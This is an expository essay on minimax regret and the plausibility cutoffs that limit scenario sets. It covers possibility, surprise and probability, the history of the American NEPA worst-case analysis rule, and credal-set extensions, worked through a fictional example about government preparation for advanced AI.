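# Plausibility cutoffs on scenario sets and the return of probability judgments

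## Minimax regret and why its list of scenarios has to stop somewhere

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing between options when decision-makers have no probabilities they trust. For every future on a list, an analyst works out how much worse each option does than the best option in that future. The rule then selects the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Planners use it for power supply, flood defence and climate policy, where investments may have to last for decades. Since only each option's largest shortfall counts, a single future can decide the result, however far-fetched it is. Analysts therefore usually restrict the list to futures they consider plausible. A plausibility cutoff is any rule or judgment for keeping some futures and dropping the rest. Critics argue that any such cutoff brings back the probabilities that users of the method hoped to avoid.

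### Options, scenarios and regret

The policies or actions that a decision maker can choose are the options. A scenario is one description of how the world may turn out, and the decision maker has no control over which scenario comes true. All the scenarios that an analysis takes into account make up the scenario set. (Economists and statisticians often say "states of nature" and "state space" for the same things.) For each option c and each scenario s the analyst estimates a loss L(c, s), in money or in some other measure. Regret is the loss from an option in a scenario, minus the loss from the best option for that scenario:

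R(c, s) = L(c, s) − min L(d, s), where the minimum runs over all options d.

The best option in a scenario has zero regret, and regret is never negative. To apply minimax regret, the analyst finds each option's largest value of R(c, s) across the scenario set and chooses the option with the lowest maximum.

An analyst with trustworthy probabilities would not need minimax regret. The analyst would weight the losses by the probabilities and choose the option with the lowest expected loss. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, point out that measuring regret would add nothing in this case. Regret subtracts the same amount from every option's loss in a given scenario, so expected regret and expected loss rank the options the same way.

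Minimax regret is meant for deep uncertainty, when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities. This definition follows the DMDU Society, an association of professionals who work on such decisions. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes disagreement about how to value the outcomes. Anderson and Zachary give British home heating as an example. By 2040 many homes may burn hydrogen, or most may have electric heat pumps, depending on what governments do, how the technology develops and what people want. A planner of power stations has to build for one or the other, and Anderson and Zachary see no reasonable way to assign probabilities to the two.

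### Where the rule comes from and why planners like it

In a 1950 book, the statistician Abraham Wald studied minimax loss, an older rule of choosing the option whose largest loss is smallest. He thought it reasonable when a prior distribution, a set of probabilities fixed before any data come in, "does not exist or is unknown". Leonard Savage reviewed the book in 1951 and suggested comparing each option with the best one for the same scenario. He claimed little originality for the idea and disliked the word "regret", which seems to come from the mathematician John Milnor. Savage found the word too emotional and thought it wrongly suggested that the decision maker always learns the loss afterwards. Orabona (2019) traces this history in *Online Learning*.

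Savage objected that minimax loss is "ultrapessimistic". Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, illustrates this with a choice between two medical treatments after a randomised trial. A health service that follows minimax loss will ignore the trial data. If it follows minimax regret and the trial is balanced, it will usually come close to choosing the treatment with the better average result.

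Public planners have another reason to like the rule, which some of them call "least worst regret". Their decisions can determine whether individual firms succeed or fail, and Anderson and Zachary observe that a clear-cut procedure without probabilities protects planners from suspicion of favouritism. In climate economics, *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) presents minimax regret as a less conservative alternative to planning for the worst case, and cites uses from carbon abatement to agricultural research spending. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) ranks climate policies by their largest regret across 100 structures for a joint model of the climate and the economy, because economists have no strong consensus on which structure is right.

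### A worked example

Suppose a government must choose between Light, Moderate and Heavy preparation for advanced AI. Its advisers have described three scenarios. AI progress is slow in A, fast and manageable in B, and fast and catastrophic in C. The losses below include the cost of preparing. The numbers are fictional, and their unit does not matter.

| Loss | A (slow) | B (fast, manageable) | C (fast, catastrophic) |
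|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0 | 6 | 60 |
| Moderate | 3 | 2 | 30 |
| Heavy | 12 | 10 | 10 |

Light is the best option in scenario A with a loss of 0, Moderate in B with 2, and Heavy in C with 10. Decision theorists nearly all agree on only one principle, that nobody should choose an option when another is at least as good in every scenario and better in some. It eliminates nothing here because each option is the best in one scenario. Subtracting the lowest loss in each column from every loss in that column gives the regrets.

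| Regret | A | B | C | Largest, with C | Largest, without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0 | 4 | 50 | 50 | 4 |
| Moderate | 3 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 3 |
| Heavy | 12 | 8 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

With C in the scenario set, the rule picks Heavy, whose largest regret is 12. Without C it picks Moderate, whose largest regret is 3.

Wald's minimax loss would give the same two results, but only by coincidence. Add a scenario in which a war ruins the economy whatever the government has spent on AI, with losses of 99 for Light, 100 for Moderate and 101 for Heavy. Minimax loss now favours Light because its loss in the war is one point lower than Moderate's, even though the war has nothing to do with the decision. The regrets in the war are only 0, 1 and 2, so minimax regret still picks Heavy. Anderson and Zachary regard it as a main attraction of minimax regret that disasters no option can soften don't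 affect the choice. They also ran a small simulation with three options, two equally likely scenarios and costs drawn at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.329 with minimax regret and 0.343 with minimax loss. This is an improvement of about 4 per cent in a toy problem, and they had to assign probabilities to the scenarios to measure it.

Minimax regret has its own defect, because its recommendation depends on which options are compared. With the war removed again, suppose someone proposes a fourth option, subsidising faster AI development, with a gain of 10 in A (a loss of −10), a loss of 6 in B and a loss of 100 in C. Its largest regret is 90, so the rule will never select it. But it improves the best result in A by 10 points, which raises Heavy's largest regret to 22 while Moderate's stays at 20, so the recommendation switches from Heavy to Moderate. Decision theorists call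 this a failure of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms competing for a contract could exploit it by submitting bids they do not expect to win. A government can at least list the options open to it, but it is much less clear how it could list everything that might happen.

### Why the list has to stop

In the example, scenario A sets Heavy's largest regret and scenario C sets the largest regrets of the other two options, so deleting B would change nothing. Anderson and Zachary prove more generally that when a decision sets n continuous quantities, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the solution. A planner choosing one number, such as how much generating capacity to buy, therefore gets an answer that depends on at most two scenarios, even if the list contains fifty. Anderson and Zachary think that planners who use minimax regret to avoid arbitrary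 probabilities often end up choosing a few scenarios just as arbitrarily.

Minimax regret does not use the probability of C, so C has the same effect on the result whether its chance is one in three or one in a billion. An analyst using probabilities would ask how high the probability of C must be before Heavy has a lower expected loss than Moderate (the break-even probability).

Adding more scenarios does not solve the problem. A new scenario can raise an option's largest regret but never lower it, and for any option, someone can imagine a scenario in which it does badly. Suppose we add one in which Heavy preparation gives the government emergency powers and a later government abuses them, with losses of 0 for Light, 20 for Moderate and 80 for Heavy. Heavy's largest regret rises to 80 and the rule chooses Moderate, even with C still on the list. Adding a catastrophe ten times as bad as C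 would make the rule choose Heavy again. If the list contained every conceivable scenario, with no ceiling on the losses, every option would have an unlimited largest regret and the rule could not rank them. Someone therefore has to decide where the list ends, and that decision can determine which policy the rule chooses.

Minimax regret theory gives little guidance about where to end the list of scenarios. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, state that the decision maker must specify the scenario set in advance, and that the theory covers only "known unknowns". Manski describes the set as subjective, containing whatever the planner believes could occur, although data may rule out some scenarios. In practice, analysts do limit the list. The climate study with 100 model structures took them from the published literature, so an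 unpublished structure could not affect its ranking. RAND describes the methods of its field, including robust decision making, as all considering "a wide range of plausible futures", which limits the list to plausible ones.

### A problem that supplies its own list

Sometimes the problem itself fixes the scenario set. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman asked how a hiker lost in a forest should walk to get out. In one version, the hiker knows that a straight road passes exactly one mile away but does not know in which direction. The scenarios are all the straight lines that touch a circle of one mile's radius around the hiker, one for each direction. The hiker therefore does not have to judge which directions are plausible.

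An obvious plan is to walk one mile straight ahead and then follow the circle all the way round, which in the worst case takes 1 + 2π, or about 7.28 miles. Henri Joris, in *Le chasseur perdu dans la forêt* (1980), explains that the hiker can instead leave the circle three quarters of the way round and walk one mile straight along the tangent. This cuts the worst case to about 6.71 miles and still guarantees reaching the road. On the shortest route, which J. R. Isbell described in 1957, the hiker walks 1.15 miles straight out, comes back to the circle along a tangent (0.58 miles), follows the circle through 210 degrees (3.67 miles) and leaves it on a straight final mile. Finch and Wetzel (2004), in *Lost in a Forest*, give the exact length as √3 + 7π/6 + 1, about 6.40 miles, and credit Joris with the complete proof. A hiker who knew the direction would walk one mile in every scenario, so regret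 is the distance walked minus one mile. Minimax loss and minimax regret therefore select the same route, with a largest regret of about 5.40 miles.

Bellman also suggested minimising the expected time to escape, which requires probabilities. *Optimal Average Disk-Inspection via Fermat's Principle* (Georgiou, 2026) proves that if all directions are equally likely, the best possible average is about 3.55 miles. The route that achieves it differs from Isbell's and has a longer worst case. Gadi Barlevy, who uses the hiker to explain worst-case reasoning in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy* (2010), grants that equal probabilities seem natural. But the hiker in Barlevy's version loses all sense of direction during a nap, so assuming equal probabilities still means holding a belief about how people turn over in their sleep.

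That answer depends on knowing the distance to the road. If the road may lie any distance away, no route has a finite worst case, because the road could always be farther off. Mathematicians therefore compare the length of the walk with the true distance to the road. The best route Georgiou reports for this version is a logarithmic spiral, which can require a walk 13.81 times that distance. Whether another route could do better is an open problem.

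Economic policymakers are in a worse position than either hiker. Barlevy stresses that most macroeconomic applications have no objective set of models to search for the worst case. Economists typically choose a benchmark model and decide how far from it they are willing to look, and they can't derive either choice from theory. The government in the AI example also has no fact like the one-mile circle that it could use to decide whether C belongs on its list.

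An adviser who wants to delete C will probably say that it is too unlikely to drive the decision. The economist Lars Svensson raised the same objection to worst-case methods. He argued that anyone who did assign probabilities might find that "highly unlikely models" determined the outcome. Barlevy replies that planners use these methods because they cannot assign probabilities, and without probabilities nobody can call the worst case unlikely. This is a fair defence of the method, but it also removes the adviser's reason for deleting C.

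## Possible, plausible and probable

The adviser could call C implausible instead of unlikely. That may be a new reason for deleting it, or the old one in more careful language, depending on what "plausible" means. Professional scenario writers don't agree on this. The futurist Ruud van der Helm (2006), in *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility*, complained that practitioners often use "possible", "plausible" and "probable" interchangeably. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, described writers who treat plausibility and probability as an either/or choice, which has helped to separate schools of scenario planning. They argued that planners should combine the two instead.

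### What the word can mean

"Plausible" has at least six meanings that matter for a scenario set.

| A plausible scenario is | Does it come in degrees? | Can it disagree with probability? |
|---|---|---|
| logically possible | No | Yes. Nearly everything is logically possible, however improbable |
| consistent with what is known | No, unless some knowledge counts as firmer than the rest | Yes. Ignorance lets in more scenarios without making them likely |
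| supported by evidence or a known mechanism | Yes | Yes. Scientists understand some very rare events well |
| coherent as a story | Yes | Yes. Extra detail can improve a story and lower its probability |
| unsurprising | Yes | Yes. Many rival scenarios can all be unsurprising |
| more probable than some threshold | Probability does, but a scenario either passes or fails | No |

Logical possibility excludes only contradictions, so it can't shorten the list much. A catastrophe ten or even a thousand times as bad as C is logically possible. Requiring scenarios to be consistent with what is known can exclude many more when the knowledge is good. Bellman's hiker could make a complete list this way, but the government in the AI example knows much less, so many more scenarios are consistent with its knowledge. They stay on the list because nobody can rule them out, which doesn't show that they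 are likely.

The British economist G. L. S. Shackle proposed a measure he called potential surprise as an alternative to probability. A person imagines that an event has happened and asks how surprising it would be. Zero surprise means the person sees nothing to prevent the event, and the maximum means the person considers it impossible. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so an adviser who has divided them among A, B and C and then thinks of a fourth scenario must take some probability away from the others. Degrees of surprise don't have to add up to a fixed total, so the adviser could find A, B and C all entirely unsurprising and add the fourth without revising any of them.

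In *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, Derbyshire uses Shackle's work to defend scenario planners' preference for plausibility over probability and their interest in extreme outcomes. Ha-Duong (2006) applies a closely related mathematical theory of possibility to the distant future in *Scenarios, probability and possible futures*. This theory usually gives each future a degree of possibility between 0 (impossible) and 1 (fully possible). The degree for "A or B" is the higher of the two degrees, whereas its probability is the sum of the two probabilities.

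Surprise and probability can differ. In a lottery with a million tickets, each has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, but nobody would be surprised to hear that ticket 402,117 had won, because some ticket had to. With other events the two are hard to tell apart, since an adviser who would be astonished by C may be astonished because C seems so unlikely. Surprise also comes in degrees, so an analyst who uses it as a plausibility cutoff still has to decide how much surprise rules a scenario out.

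A probability threshold can't conflict with probability, but using one means abandoning the aim of doing without probabilities, even if a rough estimate is enough. The result also depends on how finely the analyst describes the scenarios. If C were split into a hundred versions by the year and cause of the catastrophe, each version might fall below a threshold that C as a whole would pass.

### How detail makes a story more convincing

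The probability that two things both happen can't be higher than the probability of either one. Every detail a writer adds to a scenario therefore lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged. But details such as causes and motives also make a story convincing. In 1983 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman published a set of experiments on this conflict, two of them about forecasts.

In April 1982 they asked 245 Canadian undergraduates to estimate the probability of several events in 1983, on a nine-point scale that ran from less than 0.01 per cent to 50 per cent or more. Half the students judged the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and the other half judged the chance of a California earthquake causing a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. The geometric mean of the estimates was 2.2 per cent for the flood and 3.1 per cent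 for the earthquake and flood together.

That July they repeated the exercise with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14 per cent. The other group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, and gave an average of 0.47 per cent, more than three times as high. The effect was smaller for a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption, which averaged 0.22 per cent alone and 0.36 per cent when combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

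Nobody in these two experiments saw both versions, so no single forecaster broke the laws of probability. Part of the difference may be that the mention of Poland reminded the second group of a route to a diplomatic break that the first group had overlooked, in which case the first group's mistake was a lack of imagination. But people make the same error when they see both questions together. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65 per cent of the students made it higher. In a similar problem, 58 per cent of students made the error, but only 29 per cent did when the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men, so much of the effect came from the link between age and heart disease.

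Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than to judge how likely both are together. In one scenario, Heavy preparation gives the government emergency powers and a later government abuses them. If the chance of emergency powers is 10 per cent, and the chance of abuse once they exist is 20 per cent, the chance of both is 2 per cent. A reader who pictures the powers already in place will tend to start from 20 per cent and may not adjust downwards far enough.

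An analyst who keeps the scenarios with the best stories can also make errors of omission. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios are biased toward outcomes that follow from a chain of likely steps, such as the success of a plan. A careful plan can fail in many ways, each unlikely, and no single story captures the total chance of failure. They still thought scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible. Shackle's measure doesn't favour the more detailed story either. In the mathematical theory of possibility, two events together are never more possible than the less possible of the two, so the invasion and the diplomatic break can't be less surprising together than the break alone.

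### Known mechanisms and missing ones

Scientists understand how a large asteroid could hit the Earth, and they have found the crater from one that hit 66 million years ago. Impacts of that size happen roughly once in a hundred million years, so the chance of one in the next century is about one in a million. A cutoff based on evidence or mechanism would keep this scenario, but most probability thresholds would remove it. Like the war, it would not affect the government's choice of AI policy if it were kept, but it could determine the budget for asteroid defence.

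A US federal appeals court ruled on the reverse case in 1984. The Bureau of Land Management, which looks after federal land, wanted to spray herbicides on forests. It maintained that no credible scientific data showed the chemicals could cause cancer at any dose, so analysing the cancer risk would be guesswork. The court ordered it to analyse a worst case in which they did cause cancer. On the bureau's account, this scenario had no positive support. But a lack of data showing harm doesn't prove safety, so the scenario could still be consistent with everything known. Nor does a lack of evidence make its probability low, especially if few people have looked.

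A hypothesis can also have supporting evidence but no known mechanism. Alfred Wegener had matching fossils and coastlines to support continental drift in the 1910s, but most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s, partly because nobody could explain what moved the continents. A cutoff that required a known mechanism would have excluded a true hypothesis for half a century.

### The American worst-case rule

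The herbicide ruling applied a regulation that the government replaced two years later. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major projects and publish the results in an impact statement. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, wrote the rules for these statements in 1978. Under them, an agency that lacked important information about a possible harm and could not obtain it at a reasonable cost could still go ahead, but it had to include a "worst case analysis" along with "an indication of the probability or improbability of its occurrence".

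Nicholas Yost, the lawyer who led the drafting, meant the rule for improbable disasters. In *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis*, Yost (1983) reasoned that no sane person would go ahead with a nuclear plant that had a 60 per cent chance of melting down within ten years, so agencies needed the analysis for catastrophes that probably would not happen. In 1983 an appeals court applied the rule in this way to a proposed deepwater port at Galveston, Texas. The government objected that a supertanker losing its entire cargo in the bay was too remote a possibility to discuss. The court replied that the agency could not leave it out for that reason, because the rule already dealt with remoteness by requiring the agency to indicate the probability.

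Under the 1978 rule, then, the worst case came with an estimate of how likely it was. An impact statement can include such an estimate because it informs a decision without making it, but minimax regret is a decision rule that doesn't use probabilities.

Later in 1983 the council proposed guidance that would have required a worst-case analysis only for "reasonably foreseeable" harms. Yost objected that the phrase implies "some element of probability" and would exclude the disasters the rule was for. The council withdrew the guidance in 1984. It then asked the public whether an analysis should depend on a threshold of severity, probability or scientific credibility, and received 161 responses. It chose scientific credibility in its 1985 proposal (Federal Register, 1985).

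The council's main complaint about the old rule resembles one about minimax regret. Respondents had pointed out that "one can always conjure up a worse 'worst case' by adding an additional variable". Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies risk perception, wrote to the council that the rule had no link to the disciplines that study uncertainty, and that it was no surprise that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis". The council also cited the herbicide ruling as an example of speculation for its own sake.

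The final version, in the Federal Register (1986), required agencies to evaluate "reasonably foreseeable" harms. These included catastrophes "even if their probability of occurrence is low", as long as credible scientific evidence supported the analysis, it did not rest on pure conjecture, and it stayed within the "rule of reason", a standard of common sense that courts had developed. Some commenters wanted a definition of "credible scientific evidence". The council referred them to methods "generally accepted in the scientific community" and said that a narrower definition might not suit every kind of project. When others asked it to delete "credible", it quoted a dictionary definition of the word, "capable of being believed". Agencies also had to report opposing scientific views that met the same standard, and could then decide which they found most convincing.

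This comes close to separating plausibility from probability. An asteroid impact would pass the evidence test despite its tiny probability, and the herbicide scenario, as the bureau described it, would fail without anyone estimating how likely it was. An adviser who applied the test to C would have to ask whether credible evidence supports a path from fast AI progress to catastrophe. The 1978 rule had set no limit on the worst case but required agencies to indicate its probability. The 1986 rule set a limit and dropped that requirement, although the council encouraged agencies to include probabilities when they were reasonably reliable.

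The separation was not complete. To explain the "rule of reason", the council quoted a 1974 court decision under which agencies need not discuss "remote and highly speculative consequences". "Speculative" describes the evidence for a harm, but "remote" can easily mean improbable. Yost had tried to deal with this ambiguity in 1983 by separating harms that hardly matter, such as noise on an uninhabited island, from catastrophes that are merely unlikely. The rule itself now contained "reasonably foreseeable", the phrase Yost had objected to. In *Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements*, a 1988 article in the Michigan Law Review, Weiss even described the new rule as "a probability threshold". That description is hard to reconcile with a text that expressly includes low-probability catastrophes, but it shows how easily a lawyer could read the new wording as a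 test of probability.

### The Supreme Court and the rules today

The change reached the Supreme Court in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a dispute over a ski resort in Washington State. An appeals court had ruled that if the Forest Service could not make a reasoned assessment of the resort's effect on a herd of mule deer, it had to prepare a worst-case analysis. The appeals court knew that the Council on Environmental Quality had replaced the 1978 rule, but held that the duty survived because courts had already required such an analysis before the rule existed. Yost helped write an environmental group's brief defending the ruling.

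The Supreme Court disagreed. Earlier courts had required agencies to describe environmental effects even under great uncertainty, but had not required them to analyse the worst case. The justices found that the council had good reasons for the change, repeated the council's point that one can always invent something worse, and accepted that the old rule overemphasised "highly speculative harms". The act left the council free to choose either approach, and the Court deferred to its choice without holding that the worst-case rule had been unlawful.

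Neither version is in force today. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 order that had directed the council to write binding rules. The next month the council withdrew all its regulations under the act. It confirmed the decision in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), after receiving about 108,000 comments, most of them form letters. The act remains in force, and agencies now write their own procedures. The Department of the Interior (2026), for example, has moved most of its procedures into a departmental handbook.

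The term "reasonably foreseeable" has outlasted the regulation that defined it. The council's *Agency NEPA Procedures Template*, a model that agencies can adapt, tells them to cover "reasonably foreseeable" effects and lets them use their expert judgment to decide whether an effect is significant. In May 2025 the Supreme Court instructed lower courts to show "substantial deference" to agencies' reasonable conclusions in these reviews. An agency that considers a catastrophe too far-fetched to analyse therefore has more freedom to leave it out than the Bureau of Land Management had in 1984.

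## Cutoffs set by a range of probabilities

An adviser who doubts C can keep it without giving it an exact probability, by saying that it has at most a 10 per cent chance and leaving open how the rest divides between A and B. Many probability distributions fit that statement. One gives A 90 per cent and C 10 per cent, and another makes B certain. A set of distributions that an analyst treats as all admissible is a credal set, a term used by the philosopher Isaac Levi. The plausibility cutoff now applies to distributions, excluding those that give C more than 10 per cent, while C itself stays in the analysis.

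The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a credal set to a committee. Each member has an exact probability for everything, and the committee holds only the opinions that all its members share. The encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes Levi's description of someone who sees clearly that, on the evidence available, "making a numerically determinate judgement would be unwarranted and arbitrary". Levi did not think that people need credal sets because they are confused about their own beliefs.

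An example in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) shows how much a decision can depend on an arbitrary number. A robot delivering 1,000 cupcakes falls down some stairs and breaks either one or ten of them. The client will tolerate one broken cupcake but not ten, so the robot gains 10,000 points if it carries on with one broken and loses 10,000 if it carries on with ten. Going back for new cupcakes scores zero, and opening the box to check before deciding subtracts 4,999 points. If the two possibilities are equally likely, checking has the highest expected score, by one point. The robot should instead go back if the probability of ten broken cupcakes is 51 per cent, and carry on if the probability of one is 51 per cent.

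### Minimax regret over a set of distributions

Minimax expected regret extends minimax regret to credal sets. For each option, the analyst works out the expected regret under every admissible distribution and keeps the largest figure. With P for the credal set and p(s) for the probability that a distribution p gives to scenario s, this is

worst expected regret of c = max Σ p(s) R(c, s), where the sum runs over the scenarios and the maximum over all p in P.

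The rule selects the option with the smallest worst expected regret.

Halpern and Leung point out that ordinary minimax regret and expected loss are the two extremes of this rule. If the set contains every possible distribution, one of them puts all its probability on the scenario where an option's regret is largest. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the option's worst expected regret equals its largest regret. If the set contains a single distribution, each option has only one expected regret, and the rule ranks options as expected loss does.

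In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived a related rule, which compares options by their worst expected utility across a set of probability distributions, from a list of axioms about preferences. Anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms chooses as if using the rule with some set of distributions. Takashi Hayashi and Jörg Stoye later did the same for minimax expected regret. A government that accepts the axioms for one of these rules is following that rule, but the theorems don't specify which distributions belong in its set.

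### A ceiling on the probability of catastrophe

Let e be the highest probability the analyst allows for C, with no other restriction on the probabilities. Light has a regret of 50 in C, and its next largest is 4 in B. Its worst distribution therefore gives C probability e and B the rest, so its worst expected regret is 50e + 4(1 − e), or 4 + 46e. Moderate does worst when C has probability e and A has the rest, which gives 20e + 3(1 − e), or 3 + 17e. Heavy has no regret in C, so its worst distribution makes A certain, and its worst expected regret is 12 for any e.

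Setting e to 0 has the same effect as deleting C, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary minimax regret. Light is always worse than Moderate. Moderate beats Heavy until 3 + 17e reaches 12, at e = 9/17, or about 0.53.

C now has less effect when its chance is one in a billion than when it is one in three. A ceiling of one in a billion on C's probability adds only 17 billionths of a point to Moderate's worst expected regret. Advisers can also disagree widely about the ceiling without changing the decision, because ceilings of 1 per cent and 50 per cent both lead to Moderate.

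The ceiling at which the choice changes depends on the stakes. If every loss in C were ten times as large, Moderate's regret there would be 200 and its worst expected regret 3 + 197e. Heavy would then become the choice once the ceiling passed 4.6 per cent. If the losses had no upper limit, any ceiling above zero would leave Light and Moderate with unlimited regret. A ceiling on probability therefore limits a far-fetched scenario's influence on the choice only if somebody can also bound the damage.

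The ceiling is the highest probability of C that the credal set allows, not an estimate of how likely C is. An analyst with a single distribution would prefer Heavy to Moderate once C's probability passed a break-even point between 29 and 31 per cent, depending on how the remaining probability was divided between A and B. The ceiling has to reach 53 per cent before the choice changes to Heavy, because the credal set also contains distributions that give C zero probability, and one of these determines Heavy's worst expected regret. A floor under the probability of a catastrophe can therefore affect the choice too. If the advisers agreed that C had at least a 10 per cent chance, Heavy's worst expected regret would fall to 10.8 and the choice would change at a ceiling of 46 per cent.

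An analyst who uses a credal set makes a probability judgment openly, since "C has a probability of at most e" is a statement about probability. Critics can ask how weak that judgment can be while still settling the decision, and whether anyone can justify even a weak one.

### Regret before and after averaging

*Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules Under Severe Uncertainty* (Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes, 2024) defines regret over a credal set differently, with the regret of keeping an option being the largest expected gain from exchanging it for another. In terms of losses, the analyst first averages each option's losses under a distribution and then subtracts the lowest of these averages from each.

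By this measure, Moderate's largest regret relative to Light is 3, when A is certain. Its regret relative to Heavy is largest when C has probability e and B has the rest, at 20e − 8(1 − e) = 28e − 8. Heavy's largest regret is still 12, so the choice changes when 28e − 8 = 12, at e = 5/7, or about 0.71.

| Ceiling on C | Light, before averaging | Moderate, before averaging | Choice | Light, after averaging | Moderate, after averaging | Choice |
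|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | Moderate | 4 | 3 | Moderate |
| 0.1 | 8.6 | 4.7 | Moderate | 6.6 | 3 | Moderate |
| 0.5 | 27 | 11.5 | Moderate | 23 | 6 | Moderate |
| 0.6 | 31.6 | 13.2 | Heavy | 28.4 | 8.8 | Moderate |
| 0.8 | 40.8 | 16.6 | Heavy | 39.2 | 14.4 | Heavy |
| 1 | 50 | 20 | Heavy | 50 | 20 | Heavy |

Heavy's largest regret is 12 in every row. The two measures disagree about policy when the ceiling lies between 53 and 71 per cent.

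Under the distribution that gives C 60 per cent and A 40 per cent, Moderate's expected regret is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 20 = 13.2 if the analyst measures regret in each scenario before averaging. That figure includes the regret from not choosing Light in A and from not choosing Heavy in C, and only a government that knew which scenario was coming could avoid both. The best single option under this distribution is Heavy, with an expected loss of 10.8. Moderate's expected loss is 19.2, which is 8.4 more. The other 4.8 points of Moderate's regret are the value of knowing the scenario in advance, and they drop out if the analyst compares expected losses instead. Heavy's regret under its worst distribution doesn't fall in this way, because that distribution makes A certain and the scenario is already known.

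Regret before averaging thus compares the government with one that foresees the outcome, and regret after averaging compares it with one that knows the correct probabilities. The second comparison seems fairer if the government is unsure about the probabilities but accepts that the outcome will always depend partly on chance. Yet both measures reduce to ordinary minimax regret when the set contains every distribution, and to expected loss when it contains only one, so neither is the more natural extension. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, which doesn't use regret, would switch from Moderate to Heavy at a ceiling of one third. The same statement about C can therefore support different policies under different rules.

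Sometimes the credal set eliminates an option before any of these rules is applied. If C has a probability below 2/7, Moderate has a lower expected loss than Heavy under every admissible distribution, so a government that accepts that ceiling can discard Heavy. Nakharutai and colleagues work through a case with five options and three scenarios, in which the third scenario has a probability of at most 30 per cent and is no more likely than the first. One option does better than another in the third scenario but has a lower expected score under every admissible distribution, so it drops out. The restrictions also change the choice among the remaining options. Ordinary minimax regret would select the second option on their list, but with the restrictions the fourth has the smallest worst regret.

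### Filtering distributions by reliability

In 1982 the Swedish philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin suggested using the quality of the evidence to decide which distributions belong in the set. They started from a well-known puzzle about betting. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 green ones, while another holds 100 red and green balls in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. Exact probabilities can't explain this preference, because red and green can't both be less likely in the second urn than in the first. Gärdenfors and Sahlin explained it by proposing that 50 per cent is a reliable probability for the first urn but an unreliable one for the second.

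Their procedure begins with every probability distribution that the decision maker's information doesn't rule out. The decision maker ranks these by reliability, meaning the weight of evidence behind each, and discards those below a threshold. The decision maker then chooses the option whose lowest expected utility under the remaining distributions is highest. This amounts to planning for the worst case when there is no relevant information, and to maximising expected utility when there is full information.

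Suppose the government has three estimates for C: 5 per cent from a forecasting group with a good record, 20 per cent from a survey, and 60 per cent from an argument that nobody has tested. Suppose also that it uses the highest estimate that passes its threshold as the ceiling. A low threshold keeps all three estimates and leads to Heavy under minimax expected regret. A higher threshold removes the 60 per cent estimate and leads to Moderate. The untested argument may still be right, however, and Gärdenfors and Sahlin use the term "epistemic risk" for the danger of discarding the correct distribution.

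The evidence doesn't determine how much of this risk to accept. Weirich, in *Risk's Place in Decision Rules*, explains that the threshold depends on the decision maker's attitude to risk, so two governments with identical evidence could use different sets. Weirich also notes that Gärdenfors and Sahlin did not define reliability precisely, but encouraged readers to think of it as the likelihood that a distribution is the objectively correct one. On that reading, the filter relies on a probability judgment about the distributions themselves. This judgment can be rough, since the decision maker only has to say which distributions fall below the threshold.

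Weirich finds the procedure too strict in another way, because it lets people choose how much epistemic risk to take but then forces them to be cautious about outcomes by judging every option at its worst. He prefers a rule from the statistician I. J. Good, which permits any option that maximises expected utility under at least one admissible distribution. In the AI example, Good's rule would permit Light and Moderate under a low ceiling and all three options once the ceiling passed 2/7, so it would not give a government a single recommendation.

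### Letting data draw the boundary

With enough data, a statistical procedure can do much of the work of setting a cutoff. A confidence set contains the values of an unknown quantity that a statistical test does not reject. A procedure with 90 per cent coverage produces a set that contains the true value in 90 per cent of repeated samples. Eisenhauer, Gabler and colleagues (2022) use such sets as cutoffs in *Structural models for policy-making*. Following a suggestion of Manski's, they treat the estimated set as if it were correct and ignore every value outside it.

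Their illustration has one unknown number, θ, estimated at 3 with a standard error of 0.75. An exponential policy produces a benefit of exp(θ), and a linear policy produces 29.08 − 3θ. The benefits are almost equal at θ = 3. The 90 per cent confidence set runs from 1.76 to 4.23. At the bottom of that range the exponential policy is about 18 points worse than the linear one, and at the top the linear policy is about 52 points worse. Minimax regret therefore selects the exponential policy. A rule based only on the worst benefit would select the linear policy, whose benefit never falls below about 16 in this range, while the exponential policy's can fall below 6.

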